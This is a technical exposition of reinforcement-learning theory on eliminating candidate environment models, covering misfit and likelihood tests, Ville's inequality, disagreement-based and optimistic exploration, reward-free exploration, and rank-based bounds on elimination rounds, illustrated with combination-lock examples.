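Importance weights let the agent test all the candidate models on one batch of episodes, even though the models recommend different actions. The agent takes a uniformly random action at the tested step. To judge M′, it uses only the transitions where the random action matches the one M′ recommends, and it multiplies each by the number of actions, K. With four actions, about a quarter of the transitions count, each with weight four, so the estimate is correct on average. The weighting makes the estimate noisier, and the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to K.

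The designer chooses F, the class of test functions. Sun and colleagues require it to be rich enough to reveal errors in value. One way to ensure this is to include, for each candidate model, the function that adds the reward to the candidate's value for the next state. OLIVE eliminates value functions using the average error measured by M′'s own function of this kind. A larger class cannot reduce the measured error, so it removes at least as many wrong models.

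The choice of F determines which errors count. In the lock with one burnt-out lamp, a test of the whole next state rejects all 1,024 candidates. If F contains only the functions made from rewards and values, the candidate with the right code has a misfit of zero and survives, because those functions ignore the lamps. With richer functions the agent can learn a more complete model, but the class must then contain a candidate that predicts more of the environment correctly.

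For factored processes, Sun and colleagues choose functions that in effect measure the error of each variable separately and add up the errors. In this setting they also replace the action recommended by M′ with a uniformly random one, as in Henaff's definition, because the best policy for a factored model usually doesn't factor in the same way. Using that policy would break the structure that keeps the number of rounds low.

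### The likelihood test

*Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) scores each candidate model by its log-likelihood instead of using test functions. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to everything the agent has observed. The agent keeps every model whose score is within β of the best score in the class, and these models form a likelihood confidence set. With β = 0, it would keep only the model that fits best, which is ordinary maximum likelihood estimation. A positive β allows for the chance that noise has given another model a higher score than the true one.

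Suppose that pressing a certain button works with probability 0.8 and a candidate says 0.9. Each success counts slightly for the candidate, because it gave the success a higher probability than the truth did: ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.118. Each failure counts heavily against it, ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693. The average evidence per press in favour of the truth is therefore

0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044.

Evidence is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. With 1,000 candidates and a 5 percent risk of discarding the true model, the threshold β is ln(1,000/0.05) = 9.9 nats. Each press gives an average of 0.044 nats of evidence against the candidate, so the agent needs about 9.9/0.044 = 225 presses to discard it.

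The expected evidence reaches the threshold after 223 presses, but the actual evidence varies. Its standard deviation at that point is 4.8, so the candidate could easily remain. After about 490 presses, the candidate has been eliminated with a probability of 95 percent. For comparison, by Hoeffding's inequality, a misfit test with φ = 0.1 needs about 2,100 presses to keep the true model and discard this candidate with a joint failure probability of 5 percent. (That is four times the 530 given earlier for measurements between 0 and 1, because test functions range from −1 to 1.) The likelihood test needs fewer presses because it accounts for the lower noise of an outcome with a probability of 0.8, compared with a fair coin, while Hoeffding's inequality is based on the worst case.

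Small errors take a lot of data to detect under any test. If the candidate had given the button a 0.81 chance of working instead of 0.9, each press would yield only 0.00032 nats, and discarding the candidate would take about 31,000 presses. A large error can be detected much sooner. If the candidate had predicted that the button always works, the first failure would have probability zero under it and would reduce its log-likelihood to minus infinity, as happens to wrong codes in the original lock.

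The proof that the truth survives is short. Pick a wrong candidate and follow the ratio of its likelihood to the true model's likelihood as the data come in. Each observation multiplies the ratio by some factor. In the example, the factor is 0.9/0.8 after a success and 0.1/0.2 after a failure, and on average it is

0.8 × (0.9/0.8) + 0.2 × (0.1/0.2) = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

When we average the ratio of the candidate's probability to the true probability over possible outcomes, the true probabilities cancel, leaving the candidate's probabilities, which add up to 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets, without borrowing. His chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in twenty. If it were higher, he could average more than a dollar by stopping when he reached 20, which is impossible with fair bets. This bound is called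 Ville's inequality, and the ratio is an example of a martingale.

*Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) derives the threshold from this. For each of the |M| candidates, the probability that its ratio ever reaches |M|/δ is at most δ/|M|. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's log-likelihood ever exceeds the true model's by more than ln(|M|/δ), which gives the 9.9. The bound holds at all times at once, so the agent can check after every episode and stop whenever it likes. It can also choose its actions based on earlier results, because the average factor is 1 whatever state and action come next. The agent can therefore reuse all its old data, whereas the misfit tests start each round with a fresh batch.

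Liu and colleagues also bound the prediction error of the surviving models. For each past episode, they consider the distance between a surviving model's predictions and the truth under the policy the agent ran in that episode. They prove that the squares of these distances sum to at most a constant times β. After n episodes with the same policy, a surviving model's predictions for that policy are therefore off by at most about √(β/n). If a model that is wrong about the policy survives one round, the agent can run the policy again, and the additional data will eventually eliminate the model. A misfit test with a fixed φ and a fixed batch size has no such guarantee.

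### Infinite classes and smaller thresholds

When the class is infinite, ln |M| is infinite too, so the designer has to group similar models. Two models can be close in total variation but have very different log-likelihoods if one of them gives some observation a probability near zero. Liu and colleagues therefore count brackets instead of grid points. A bracket is a pair of functions with every model in the group between them on every possible observation, so an upper bound on the upper function's likelihood also bounds the likelihood of each model in the group.

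For problems with hidden states, *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) sets β to a constant times [H(S²A + SO) ln(SAOHK) + ln(K/δ)], with S hidden states, A actions, O possible observations, H steps and K episodes. The factor before the first logarithm roughly counts the free probabilities in the model. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 observations, 10 steps and a million episodes, the expression in brackets is about 137,000, compared with 9.9 for a thousand candidates. With a threshold this loose, the agent drops a wrong model only after a very long record of bad predictions.

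Most of the 9.9 is also avoidable. The term ln |M| is the price of comparing every candidate with a winner chosen after seeing the data, since the likelihood ratio of that winner is not a martingale. Kirschner and colleagues describe two ways to avoid it:

- **Predicting as the data arrive.** Before each observation, the agent commits to an estimate based on earlier data only, and it compares every candidate with this running prediction. One application of Ville's inequality is enough, and the margin is ln(1/δ), or 3.0 at 5 percent, however many candidates there are. The running prediction will be poor at first, however, and its early mistakes loosen the test. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) describes this as a classic recipe, in use since at least 1970, whose tightness depends on the quality of the predictions.
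- **Averaging over the candidates.** The agent compares each candidate with a weighted average of all the candidates' likelihoods, using weights it chose in advance. If the weights are equal, the test is never looser than the one with ln(|M|/δ). If 100 of the 1,000 candidates fit as well as the best one, the margin falls from 9.9 to at most 5.3.

### Two ways to be wrong

A test can discard the true model (a Type I error) or keep a bad one (a Type II error), and any threshold trades one error against the other. An agent can easily avoid Type I errors alone without learning anything. As Kirschner and colleagues point out, an agent that never discards a model always keeps the true one, and an agent that keeps a random 95 percent of the models, regardless of the data, keeps the true one 95 percent of the time.

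For the button with a true success rate of 0.8, a class of 1,000 models and a candidate that says 0.9, the trade looks like this:

| Accepted risk of losing the truth | β | Presses for the expected evidence to reach β |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 7.6 | 171 |
| 5 percent | 9.9 | 223 |
| 0.1 percent | 13.8 | 311 |
| one in a million | 20.7 | 467 |

Cutting the test's risk of error 50,000-fold, from 5 percent to one in a million, only about doubles the data required. With a million candidate models and a 5 percent risk, the test requires about 379 presses.

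Eliminating the true model is worse than keeping a bad one, because the algorithm cannot restore a model it has eliminated. A bad model that survives leads to more episodes, but a later policy may still produce data that rules it out. Since a more cautious threshold adds few episodes, it makes sense as long as it does not let the agent get stuck.

### What each test needs

The tests place different demands on the candidates:

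| Test | What a candidate must provide | Test functions |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit with a chosen class of functions | Samples of next states and rewards | The designer supplies them, and they must reveal errors in value |
| Misfit with total variation (Scheffé) | Samples, and which of two candidates gives an outcome the higher probability | The agent builds them from pairs of candidates |
| Likelihood | The probability of each observed outcome | None |

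A physics simulator can often generate a next state without being able to give the probability of a particular one. The likelihood test and the Scheffé construction then can't be used, but a misfit test with known functions still works. *SLICE* (2026) addresses the same problem for statistical inference in general. It replaces likelihood ratios with other non-negative scores whose average is at most 1 if the candidate is true. The agent multiplies the scores together and discards a candidate when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of discarding the true model. For a 5 percent risk, the threshold is 20. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of candidates, because each has its own test and only the true one has to pass.

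The likelihood test works even when the agent can't see the state, because it needs only the probability of an episode's whole sequence of actions and observations. Both forms of misfit compare predictions for the next state given the current one, so they need states that the agent can observe. The agent's own action probabilities are the same in every candidate's likelihood, so they cancel when candidates are compared. *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (2023) studies agents that also choose which information about the hidden state to request. It reuses the proof that the true model survives elimination, changing only the record of an episode to include the requests.

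The tests also behave differently when no candidate is right. A misfit test checks each model separately against the data, so it can reject them all. The likelihood test compares the models with one another, so the best-scoring model always passes, however badly it predicts. This helps in the lock with the burnt-out lamp, where every candidate loses the same 0.693 nats per press for that lamp, so the losses cancel and the right code survives. It is a problem in the lock with the jammed third position. If every candidate allows a one percent chance that any press goes wrong, they all keep making the same bad prediction at that position, but the likelihood test still keeps the best of them, and the agent gets no sign that they are all wrong.

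The likelihood test also penalizes errors about rare events much more heavily. If an event happens once in a thousand presses and a model gives it zero probability, the model's misfit is only 0.002, small enough to pass under any practical φ, but its likelihood falls to zero the first time the event occurs. A designer using the likelihood test should therefore give every conceivable outcome at least a small probability in every candidate.

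## Choosing which policy to run next, and when to stop

A test can reject a wrong model only with data from states where the model's predictions fail. The agent has to reach such states without knowing which of the surviving models is wrong or where its predictions fail. But it can compute where the predictions of two surviving models differ.

### The disagreement rule

Take a policy π and two surviving models, M and M′. Each model gives a probability to every possible run, meaning every sequence of states and actions in an episode. The disagreement is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities:

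D(π, M, M′) = Σ over runs | P_M(run) − P_M′(run) |.

It is 0 if the models predict the same thing under π, and 2 if no run is possible under both. In Henaff's definition, the last action is random rather than chosen by π, which matches the random action in the misfit test.

DREEM, Henaff's algorithm, searches all policies for the one on which two surviving models disagree most. If that disagreement exceeds ε/A, where ε is the acceptable loss and A is the number of actions, the agent explores with that policy. Otherwise it stops, picks any surviving model, and returns that model's best policy.

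The threshold lets the agent ignore things that rarely happen. With two buttons and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.05. Suppose that in one episode out of a hundred, whatever the agent presses, a trapdoor drops it into a cellar about which the models disagree completely. The resulting disagreement is at most 0.02, so the agent stops without studying the cellar. If an episode can earn at most 1, ignoring the cellar lowers the agent's average reward per episode by at most 0.01.

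### Disagreement exposes a wrong model

Henaff's first lemma relates disagreement, which the agent can compute, to misfit, which it can only measure by acting. The proof first compares one model M with the real environment.

Hybrid environment k behaves like the real environment for the first k steps of an episode and like M afterwards, so hybrid 0 is M and hybrid H is the real environment. Hybrids k − 1 and k differ only at step k. Both follow the real environment until then, so they reach the same states with the same probabilities. After step k, both follow M, and applying the same transitions to two distributions can't move them further apart. The distance between the two hybrids is therefore the average error of M's prediction at step k, over the states π visits and the actions it takes in the real environment.

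Misfit averages the error over all A actions equally. The error for π's own actions can be larger, but at most A times as large. Adding up the distances between neighbouring hybrids gives

D(π, M, reality) ≤ A · [ W(π, M, 1) + … + W(π, M, H) ],

where W(π, M, h) is the misfit at step h.

If M and M′ disagree by more than α, at least one of them is more than α/2 away from reality, and at some step its misfit exceeds α/(2AH). Henaff states the lemma with 4 in place of 2, which is weaker but enough.

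With α = ε/A, Henaff's version guarantees a misfit above ε/(4A²H). For the lock with ε = 0.1, that is 0.000625, while a wrong digit produces a misfit of 2 once the agent reaches it. The bound is so small because it covers the worst case, where the disagreement is barely above the threshold and the model's error is spread thinly over all ten steps. The data needed to detect a misfit grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting one as small as the bound takes data that grows with the fourth power of the number of actions. Going from two buttons to four means sixteen times as many episodes. One reviewer of Henaff's paper asked whether the algorithm could be improved to handle very large or infinite sets of actions.

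If a misfit of this size exceeds the elimination threshold, every exploratory round discards at least one model. The loop must therefore end, but this argument only limits the number of rounds to the number of models.

### Agreement justifies stopping

The second lemma covers the case where no policy produces much disagreement. Assume that the total reward of an episode is between 0 and 1, that the true model has survived, and that the agent's search includes the best policy for every candidate. Let M̂ be whichever surviving model the agent picks, π̂ the best policy under M̂, and π* the best policy under the true model.

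M̂ and the true model are both survivors, so under every policy they disagree by at most ε/A when the last action is chosen uniformly at random. The random choice matches the policy's own action with probability 1/A, so when the policy chooses the last action itself, the disagreement is at most A times as large, which is ε. This is why the threshold divides ε by A.

A policy's value is the sum, over all runs, of each run's probability times its total reward. No run earns more than 1, so the value of any policy under M̂ is within ε of its real value. Three steps then bound the loss:

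V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε  (the two values of π̂ are close)

  ≥ V̂(π*) − ε  (π̂ is the best policy under M̂)

  ≥ V(π*) − 2ε  (the two values of π* are close).

Here V is the real value and V̂ the value under M̂.

Henaff's printed proof bounds only the gap for π*, and concludes that the loss is at most ε. This means M̂ can't greatly underestimate the value of π*, but it might also overestimate the value of the policy that is optimal in M̂. If both errors were close to ε, the loss would be almost 2ε. A full proof needs to bound both gaps, which at first sight gives a guarantee of 2ε rather than the ε the theorem claims.

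A tighter bound fixes this. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so any probability that M̂ adds to some runs is taken from others. The amount moved is half the total variation distance. If an episode's total reward can't exceed 1, moving probability p from one run to another changes the value by at most p. Each gap is therefore at most ε/2 and their sum is at most ε, so the theorem holds as stated. If the total reward could reach H, the threshold would have to be H times smaller.

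An exact search matters mainly for deciding when to stop. The first lemma applies to any policy, so an agent can still explore usefully if it finds a fairly large disagreement but not the largest. The second lemma requires the disagreement to be small for every policy, so an agent with a poor search may miss a large disagreement and stop too soon.

### Optimism

Sun and colleagues instead choose policies by predicted reward. In each round, the agent computes the best policy for every surviving model and the value that model predicts for it. It runs the policy with the highest predicted value and measures the average reward. If the average is within ε/2 of the prediction, the agent stops and returns the policy.

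Sun and colleagues have the agent run enough episodes to estimate the average return to within ε/8. The policy it outputs then achieves at least the predicted return minus 5ε/8, and no policy can achieve more than the prediction as long as the true model has not been eliminated.

If the policy earns less than predicted, the model must be wrong somewhere along the way, and the agent has to find out where. Let V_M(s) be the reward that M predicts from state s to the end of the episode. During real episodes, the agent can compute

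V_M(s_h) − r_h − V_M(s_{h+1})

at each step h. The average of this quantity is called the Bellman error. It is zero on average if M is right, because the predicted reward should fall by exactly the amount just collected. In the sum over all steps, each V_M(s_{h+1}) cancels against the next term, leaving the value predicted at the start minus the reward actually earned. The shortfall is therefore exactly the sum of the Bellman errors, and at least one step must account for 1/H of it or more.

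When the agent doesn't stop, the true shortfall is at least 3ε/8, so some step has a Bellman error of at least 3ε/(8H). The agent measures these errors to within ε/(8H), so it always finds a step where the measured error is at least ε/(4H). It then collects new episodes with a random action at that step and discards the surviving models that predict that step badly, which always include the optimistic model.

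Suppose the lock's true code is 0110100110 and the agent tries a surviving model with the code 0110000000. The model predicts a reward of 1 at the start and after each of the first four presses. At the fifth press the lock goes dead, and the predicted reward drops from 1 to 0. The Bellman error is 1 at step 5 and 0 everywhere else, so the agent can locate the mistake and test that digit.

In a noisy environment, the stopping test requires many episodes. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring an average reward to within ε/8 takes about 11,800 episodes when ε = 0.1 and the allowed chance of error is 5 percent, and the agent has to do this every round. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues is also optimistic, but it eliminates models by likelihood and has no stopping test. It runs for a fixed number of rounds and returns one of the policies it has run, chosen at random. Their theorem bounds the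 average shortfall of all these policies, so a random one is good on average. Posterior sampling, which is related to optimism, draws a model at random, weighted by plausibility, and runs that model's best policy.

### Misleading rewards

Henaff ran experiments on a lock whose small rewards discourage the agent from opening it. The agent receives −1/H for each step on which it stays live, 0.1 for entering a dead state, and 5 for opening the lock. With ten steps, a learner that repeats what has earned reward so far will learn to enter a dead state on the first press, because that earns 0.1 at once, while trying to open the lock loses 0.1 per correct press and almost always fails.

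Neither elimination method has this problem. Under each surviving code, entering that code's ten digits would earn a total reward of about 4, so an optimistic agent always tries a complete code. It learns at least one digit from each failure and needs at most eleven episodes to open the lock. An agent that follows disagreement ignores rewards until it stops exploring, and it needs at most ten exploratory episodes, as on the original lock.

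The two methods behave differently if the prize is 0.5 instead of 5. Opening the lock now gives a negative total reward, and the best policy is to kill the lock at once for 0.1. The optimistic agent finds this policy in at most two episodes. It presses a button that some surviving code predicts will kill the lock, and if the lock stays live, it presses the other button in the next episode. Its reward then matches the prediction, so it stops with at least 512 codes left, because it doesn't need the other nine digits. The disagreement agent still learns all ten digits before it computes that the best policy is to kill the lock at once.

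### A region that doesn't matter

Suppose the original lock has a third button that works only on the first press and takes the agent into a maze. The next nine presses are left or right turns that lead to one of 512 rooms. Each room has a lamp that is always red or always green, and nothing in the maze earns any reward. The candidates cover every combination of lamp colours, so they number 1,024 × 2⁵¹².

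The optimistic agent never enters the maze because no surviving model predicts any reward there. It therefore opens the lock in at most eleven episodes, without determining any of the lamp colours.

The disagreement agent has to visit every room. Two models that differ about a single lamp predict entirely different final states for the policy that leads to it, so the disagreement stays at 2 until the agent has been there. The agent sees one room per episode and learns nothing there about the others, so it needs 512 extra episodes to learn facts that don't matter for its task. It would need far fewer if the lamps flickered at random and all the candidates predicted this, because the models would then agree, however unpredictable the lamps were.

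The extra episodes help with later tasks. Suppose that after the agent has finished exploring, it is given a new reward for reaching a room with a red lamp. The disagreement agent can plan the route immediately. The optimistic agent has to explore again, and if only one of the lamps is red, it needs about 256 episodes on average to find it. It has to repeat this search for every new task of this kind.

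### The price of serving every reward

*Reward-free exploration* means learning an environment well enough to plan for any reward function revealed later. DREEM's stopping condition achieves this as a by-product, because the surviving models nearly agree about every policy in the class, whatever the reward. The only requirement is that the policy class also contains the best policies for the new reward.

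*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced this setting for environments with few states. With S states, A actions and H steps, its algorithm needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes to compute policies within ε of the best for any number of reward functions. R-max would need on the order of H¹¹S²A/ε³. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proved that the fewest episodes possible is about H³S²A/ε² when transitions can change from step to step, which earlier algorithms had already reached. For a single known reward, the minimum is about H³SA/ε², so preparing for every reward takes about S times as many episodes.

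The factor comes from how much the agent has to know about each transition. If the reward is fixed in advance, the agent only needs to know the average reward to expect from the next state, which is one number per state and action. If someone can choose the reward after seeing the agent's model, they can put it where the model is wrong, so all S next-state probabilities have to be accurate at once. Choosing whether to test models with a few value functions or with total variation distance involves the same trade-off.

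Reward-agnostic exploration is a middle ground that needs fewer episodes. The later reward comes from a list fixed in advance, whose length is polynomial in S, A and H. Ridel and Cohen give an algorithm that uses about H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε episodes. The first term matches the one for a single reward, but the second is larger until ε falls below 1/(SH). With 100 states and 10 steps, the full saving in episodes appears only for target errors below 0.001, although some of it appears below 0.1.

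These algorithms explore by coverage. They look for a mixture of policies that visits every reachable state and action often enough, then estimate all the transitions from the data. Ridel and Cohen do this with a single run of a learning algorithm on a sequence of artificial rewards. Coverage does not use prior knowledge about the environment. If all the candidates in the maze already agreed on the lamp colours, an agent that aims for coverage would still visit the 512 rooms, while one that explores where the candidates disagree would skip them.

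For larger environments, Liu and colleagues give a reward-free version of their likelihood algorithm that uses the disagreement rule directly. In each round, the agent runs the policy on which two models in its confidence set differ most. After K rounds it returns any surviving model. That model's error shrinks roughly as 1/√K under every policy at once, and the bound does not depend on the number of states. Both this guarantee and the optimistic one require a limit on how often a model can fit all the earlier data and still be wrong about the next policy. The reward-free condition is stronger because the limit must hold for all policies, not only those that are best under some candidate model. Every example in their paper satisfies both conditions, including factored processes and several problems with hidden states. *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (2022)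 defines a measure of difficulty for reward-free learning in any model class, and uses it to bound the data its algorithm needs and to prove a lower bound for any algorithm.

After exploring with the disagreement rule, the agent needs to know the reward function in order to plan, and a reviewer of Henaff's paper considered this assumption too strong. The reviewer was concerned that comparing predicted states is enough only if the states determine the reward. An agent can get around this by treating the reward as part of the next state, so that every candidate model predicts it. Two models that differ only in where the reward is will then disagree, and the agent will explore to find out which is right.

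### Informative actions that earn nothing

Optimism has another weakness even when there are no later tasks. An optimistic agent runs only policies that might be the best, so it won't run a policy already known to be bad, even if that policy would be the most informative.

Suppose that pressing a third button twice at the start ends the episode with no reward but shows the lock's code on a screen. This earns nothing under every surviving code, so it is never the best policy. The optimistic agent keeps trying complete codes and may need eleven episodes instead of two. With a thousand-digit lock, it may need 1,001. The random action that Sun and colleagues use for testing doesn't help much, because it replaces only one press and showing the code takes two.

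*Beyond No Regret* (2021) proves that algorithms with low regret, meaning a small total shortfall in reward during learning, can need arbitrarily many times more episodes than necessary to find a near-best policy in some environments. In the worst case over all environments, they are as good as any at this task. In the paper's example, the best action in the first state rarely leads to a later state where the agent still has to learn what to do. A worse first action leads there often, but a low-regret algorithm seldom takes it because it earns less reward. The result applies to standard optimistic algorithms, which have low regret, and the paper notes that it extends to other algorithms that take only actions that might be optimal.

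An agent that follows disagreement may press the third button twice, but it has no particular reason to prefer doing so. The disagreement for that policy is 2, because any two codes predict different screens. It is also 2 for a policy that tries the next digit, because two codes that differ in that digit predict entirely different runs. The rule scores each policy only by the pair of models that differ most, so a policy that identifies the whole code gets the same score as one that halves the list. Depending on how it breaks the tie, the agent needs one exploratory episode or as many as ten. If the rule instead counted how many models each policy is expected to eliminate, the agent would press the third button twice.

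According to *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026), even for environments with few states, every existing algorithm for finding a near-best policy required intractable computation, needed too many episodes when the allowed failure probability was very small, or chose its actions with methods designed for earning reward.

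## Bounding the number of elimination rounds by a rank

If each exploratory round is only guaranteed to eliminate one model, a million candidates could take up to 999,999 rounds, each with its own batch of episodes. The batch size barely grows with the number of models, but this helps little if the number of batches grows in proportion to the number of models.

The bound is useful only if a few rounds remove nearly all the wrong models. This happens when the models' errors are related, so a policy that exposes one wrong model also exposes many others. Henaff uses the rank of a table to measure how closely the errors are related.

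### The table of misfits

For each step h, the table has a row for every policy in Π and a column for every model in M. Each entry is the misfit W(π, M, h), the average error of M's predictions at step h in the states that π visits in the real environment. The table is used only in the proof, and the agent never sees it because its entries depend on the real environment.

The table has rank d if d is the smallest number that allows the following. Each policy gets a list of d numbers, u(π), each model gets a list of d numbers, v(M), and every entry is the product of the two lists:

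W(π, M, h) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d.

Every row is then a combination of d basic rows, however many policies there are. The misfit rank is the largest rank among the H tables. The proof also needs an upper bound β on the product of the lengths of u(π) and v(M), but β appears only inside a logarithm.

In the ten-step lock, the table for step 4 looks like this:

| Policy | Codes with the right fourth digit | Codes with the wrong fourth digit |
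|---|---|---|
| Enters the first three digits correctly | 0 | 2 |
| Presses the first three buttons at random | 0 | 0.25 |
| Starts with a wrong digit | 0 | 0 |

The full table has 1,024 columns, but each is identical to one of these two. Its rank is 1 because each entry is the product of u(π), the probability that the lock is still live, and v(M), which is either 0 or 2. A single policy that keeps the lock live for three presses therefore reveals every code with the wrong fourth digit. The thirty flickering lamps multiply the number of states by more than a billion but don't change the table.

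### Environments with a low rank

In an environment with S states, the misfit rank is at most S. To prove this, write the misfit as an average over the states π can reach:

W(π, M, h) = Σ_s P(π reaches s) · e(M, s),

where e(M, s) is the error of M in state s, averaged over all actions. Each of the S terms multiplies a number that depends only on the policy by a number that depends only on the model, which is exactly the form that the definition of rank requires. The probabilities add up to 1, so the length of u(π) is at most 1. The errors are at most 2 each, so the length of v(M) is at most 2√S, and β can be 2√S.

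Testing a random action gives a smaller bound on the rank. If the agent instead tested the action chosen by π, the error in each state would depend on the policy as well as the model. The sum would then need a term for every state and action, and the proof would only show that the rank is at most S·A.

The rank can be small even when the number of states is very large. Suppose that, after each action, the real environment picks one of c categories and then draws the next state from that category's distribution. A policy can influence the next state only by changing the probabilities of the categories. The misfit is therefore a sum of c terms, where each term is the probability of a category times M's average error over states drawn from it, and the rank is at most c. Henaff proves this for any environment whose table of transition probabilities is a product of two matrices with inner dimension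 c. Only the real environment needs this structure, and the candidates can be arbitrary. A robot with a noisy camera may never receive the same image twice, but if each image depends only on noise and on which of 100 positions the robot occupies, the rank is at most 100.

For factored processes, Henaff states that the rank is at most L, the number of parameters in the transition tables, and refers to Sun and colleagues for the proof. However, Sun and colleagues prove it for a misfit that adds up the errors for each variable separately. Henaff's misfit measures the error for the whole next state, and the bound can then fail. Suppose a machine has two components that the agent can switch on. In reality, a component that is on stays on, but some candidates predict that component 1, component 2 or both will switch off by themselves. The misfits for the whole state are:

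| Components switched on | Model wrong about 1 | Model wrong about 2 | Model wrong about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the errors were added up, the last entry would be 4 and the third row would be the sum of the other two, so the rank would be 2. The last entry is instead 2, which makes the rank 3. For twenty such components, the rank is 20 if the errors are added up and 2²⁰ − 1, over a million, if they are not. If the agent sets one component per step with two actions, L is only 3,360.

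An agent can avoid this problem by using the summed misfit, as Sun and colleagues do. The error for the whole next state is never larger than this sum, so a policy that produces disagreement still exposes a large enough misfit. In the machine with twenty components, four actions and two parents per component, the rank at each step is at most 320, although the machine has about a million states. However, summing widens the range of possible test results, which multiplies the number of episodes per round by the square of the number of variables.

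### Counting rounds with exact tests

Suppose the agent could measure misfits exactly and discarded every model with a misfit above zero. Consider only the rounds that expose a wrong model at a particular step h. After a few of these rounds, u(π)·v(M) is zero for every surviving model M and every policy π run in them. If the next policy π′ exposes a survivor M at step h, then u(π′)·v(M) is not zero. So the list u(π′) can't be a linear combination of the earlier lists, because any such combination would also have a zero product with v(M).

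In d dimensions, at most d lists can be linearly independent. Each step can therefore account for at most d rounds, and the loop takes at most H·d rounds. In the lock, this bound is ten rounds, which matches the worst case of ten exploratory episodes. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* gives this argument for an algorithm that eliminates value functions.

The argument fails when the measurements are noisy, because we then know only that a surviving model's misfit is small, not that it is zero. Two lists that point in almost the same direction still count as independent. We therefore need to show that each new test points in a substantially different direction from the earlier ones.

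### The ellipsoid argument

The vector v(M) can be treated as the position of model M in d-dimensional space. The policy the agent runs gives a vector u, and the misfit of M is its distance from the origin along u, multiplied by the length of u.

Two quantities determine how much a round achieves. If every misfit estimate is within φ of the truth, each surviving model has a misfit of at most 2φ. The survivors therefore lie in a thin slab around the origin, perpendicular to u. On the other hand, the agent explores only when two models disagree enough to guarantee a large misfit. The previous section put this at ε/(4A²H) for episodes that earn at most 1 in total. Henaff's theorem allows a reward of up to 1 at every step, which costs another factor of H, so the guaranteed misfit is ε/(4H²A²). With the threshold

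φ = ε / (24 H² A² √d),

this equals 6√d·φ. At least one model therefore lies 3√d times as far out as the edge of the slab, and the test removes it together with everything else outside.

The proof measures progress by the volume of an ellipsoid that contains the remaining models, and shows that each cut shrinks this volume. Stretching the space turns the current ellipsoid into a ball of radius 1 and multiplies all volumes by the same factor. The slab then extends at most a = 1/(3√d) to either side of the centre. The smallest ellipsoid that contains the part of the ball inside the slab has a radius of a√d = 1/3 across the slab and √((1 − a²)·d/(d − 1)) in every other direction.

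With d = 3, the radius across the slab falls from 1 to 0.33, and the other two radii grow from 1 to 1.20. The new volume is 0.33 × 1.20 × 1.20 ≈ 0.48 of the old one. This volume ratio rises with d but never exceeds e^(4/9)/3, or about 0.52, which is below the 3/5 in the published lemma.

This calculation also shows why φ contains √d. Because ellipsoids bulge in the middle, the ellipsoid around the slice is √d times as thick as the slab. The cut therefore reduces the volume only if the slab is thinner than 1/√d of the ball.

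The ellipsoid can't shrink forever. Let Φ be the greatest length of any u(π) and Ψ the greatest length of any v(M), with β = ΦΨ. At the start, a ball of radius Ψ contains every model. Any point within 2φ/Φ of the origin satisfies the condition for survival whatever policy the agent runs, so every later ellipsoid contains a ball of this radius. The volume can therefore fall by a factor of at most (β/2φ)^d. At 3/5 per round, this takes at most d·ln(β/2φ)/ln(5/3) rounds. Each of the H steps has its own ellipsoid, and every exploratory round shrinks at least one of them, so the number of rounds is at most

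T = H d ln(β/2φ) / ln(5/3).

Noise thus adds only a logarithmic factor to the H·d rounds needed with exact tests. The bound doesn't depend on the number of candidate models. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* adapts the volume lemma from work by Todd in 1982 and compares the method to the ellipsoid algorithm for linear programming, which also repeatedly cuts an ellipsoid and encloses what is left in a new one.

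### The number of episodes

In each round, estimating every misfit to within φ takes a number of episodes n that grows as 1/φ². With the constants from Henaff's proof,

n = 36,864 · H⁴ A⁴ d · ln(4TH|M||Π|/δ) / ε².

Multiplying this by the number of rounds gives the main theorem. If the true model is among the candidates, Π contains the best policy for each of them, and the agent can plan exactly, then with probability at least 1 − δ DREEM returns a policy within ε of the best after at most about

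H⁵ d² A⁴ ln(|M||Π|/δ) / ε²

episodes, ignoring constants and other logarithms. Each factor has a definite origin:

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1/ε² | Detecting an error of a given size takes data in proportion to one over its square |
| H⁵ | The threshold φ contains 1/H², because the disagreement and the model's error can both be spread over H steps. Squaring it gives H⁴, and the H ellipsoids give one more H |
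| A⁴ | φ contains 1/A², with one A from the stopping rule and one from testing random actions. Squaring it gives A⁴ |
| d² | The slab must be thinner by √d, which costs a factor of d in data, and the number of rounds is proportional to d |
| ln(\|M\|\|Π\|/δ) | The estimates must be accurate for all models and policies at once |

Henaff's experiments include a noisy lock with four buttons and three underlying states at each level. The agent sees the state along with random bits, so there are many more possible observations than states, but the rank is at most 3. For a lock with five levels, setting ε = 0.1 and β = 2√3 gives a φ of about 0.000006 and a β/2φ of 288,000, and the bound on the number of rounds is 369. The bound would be 258 with the exact volume ratio of 0.48 and 15 with noiseless tests.

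The leading term H⁵d²A⁴/ε² is 720 million episodes before the constants and logarithms, which are large. With a thousand models, a thousand policies and δ = 0.05, the proof requires about 4.6 × 10¹³ episodes per round and 1.7 × 10¹⁶ in total, which would take more than 500,000 years at a thousand episodes per second. The total should be five times larger still, because Henaff counts one batch per round, but each of the five steps needs its own.

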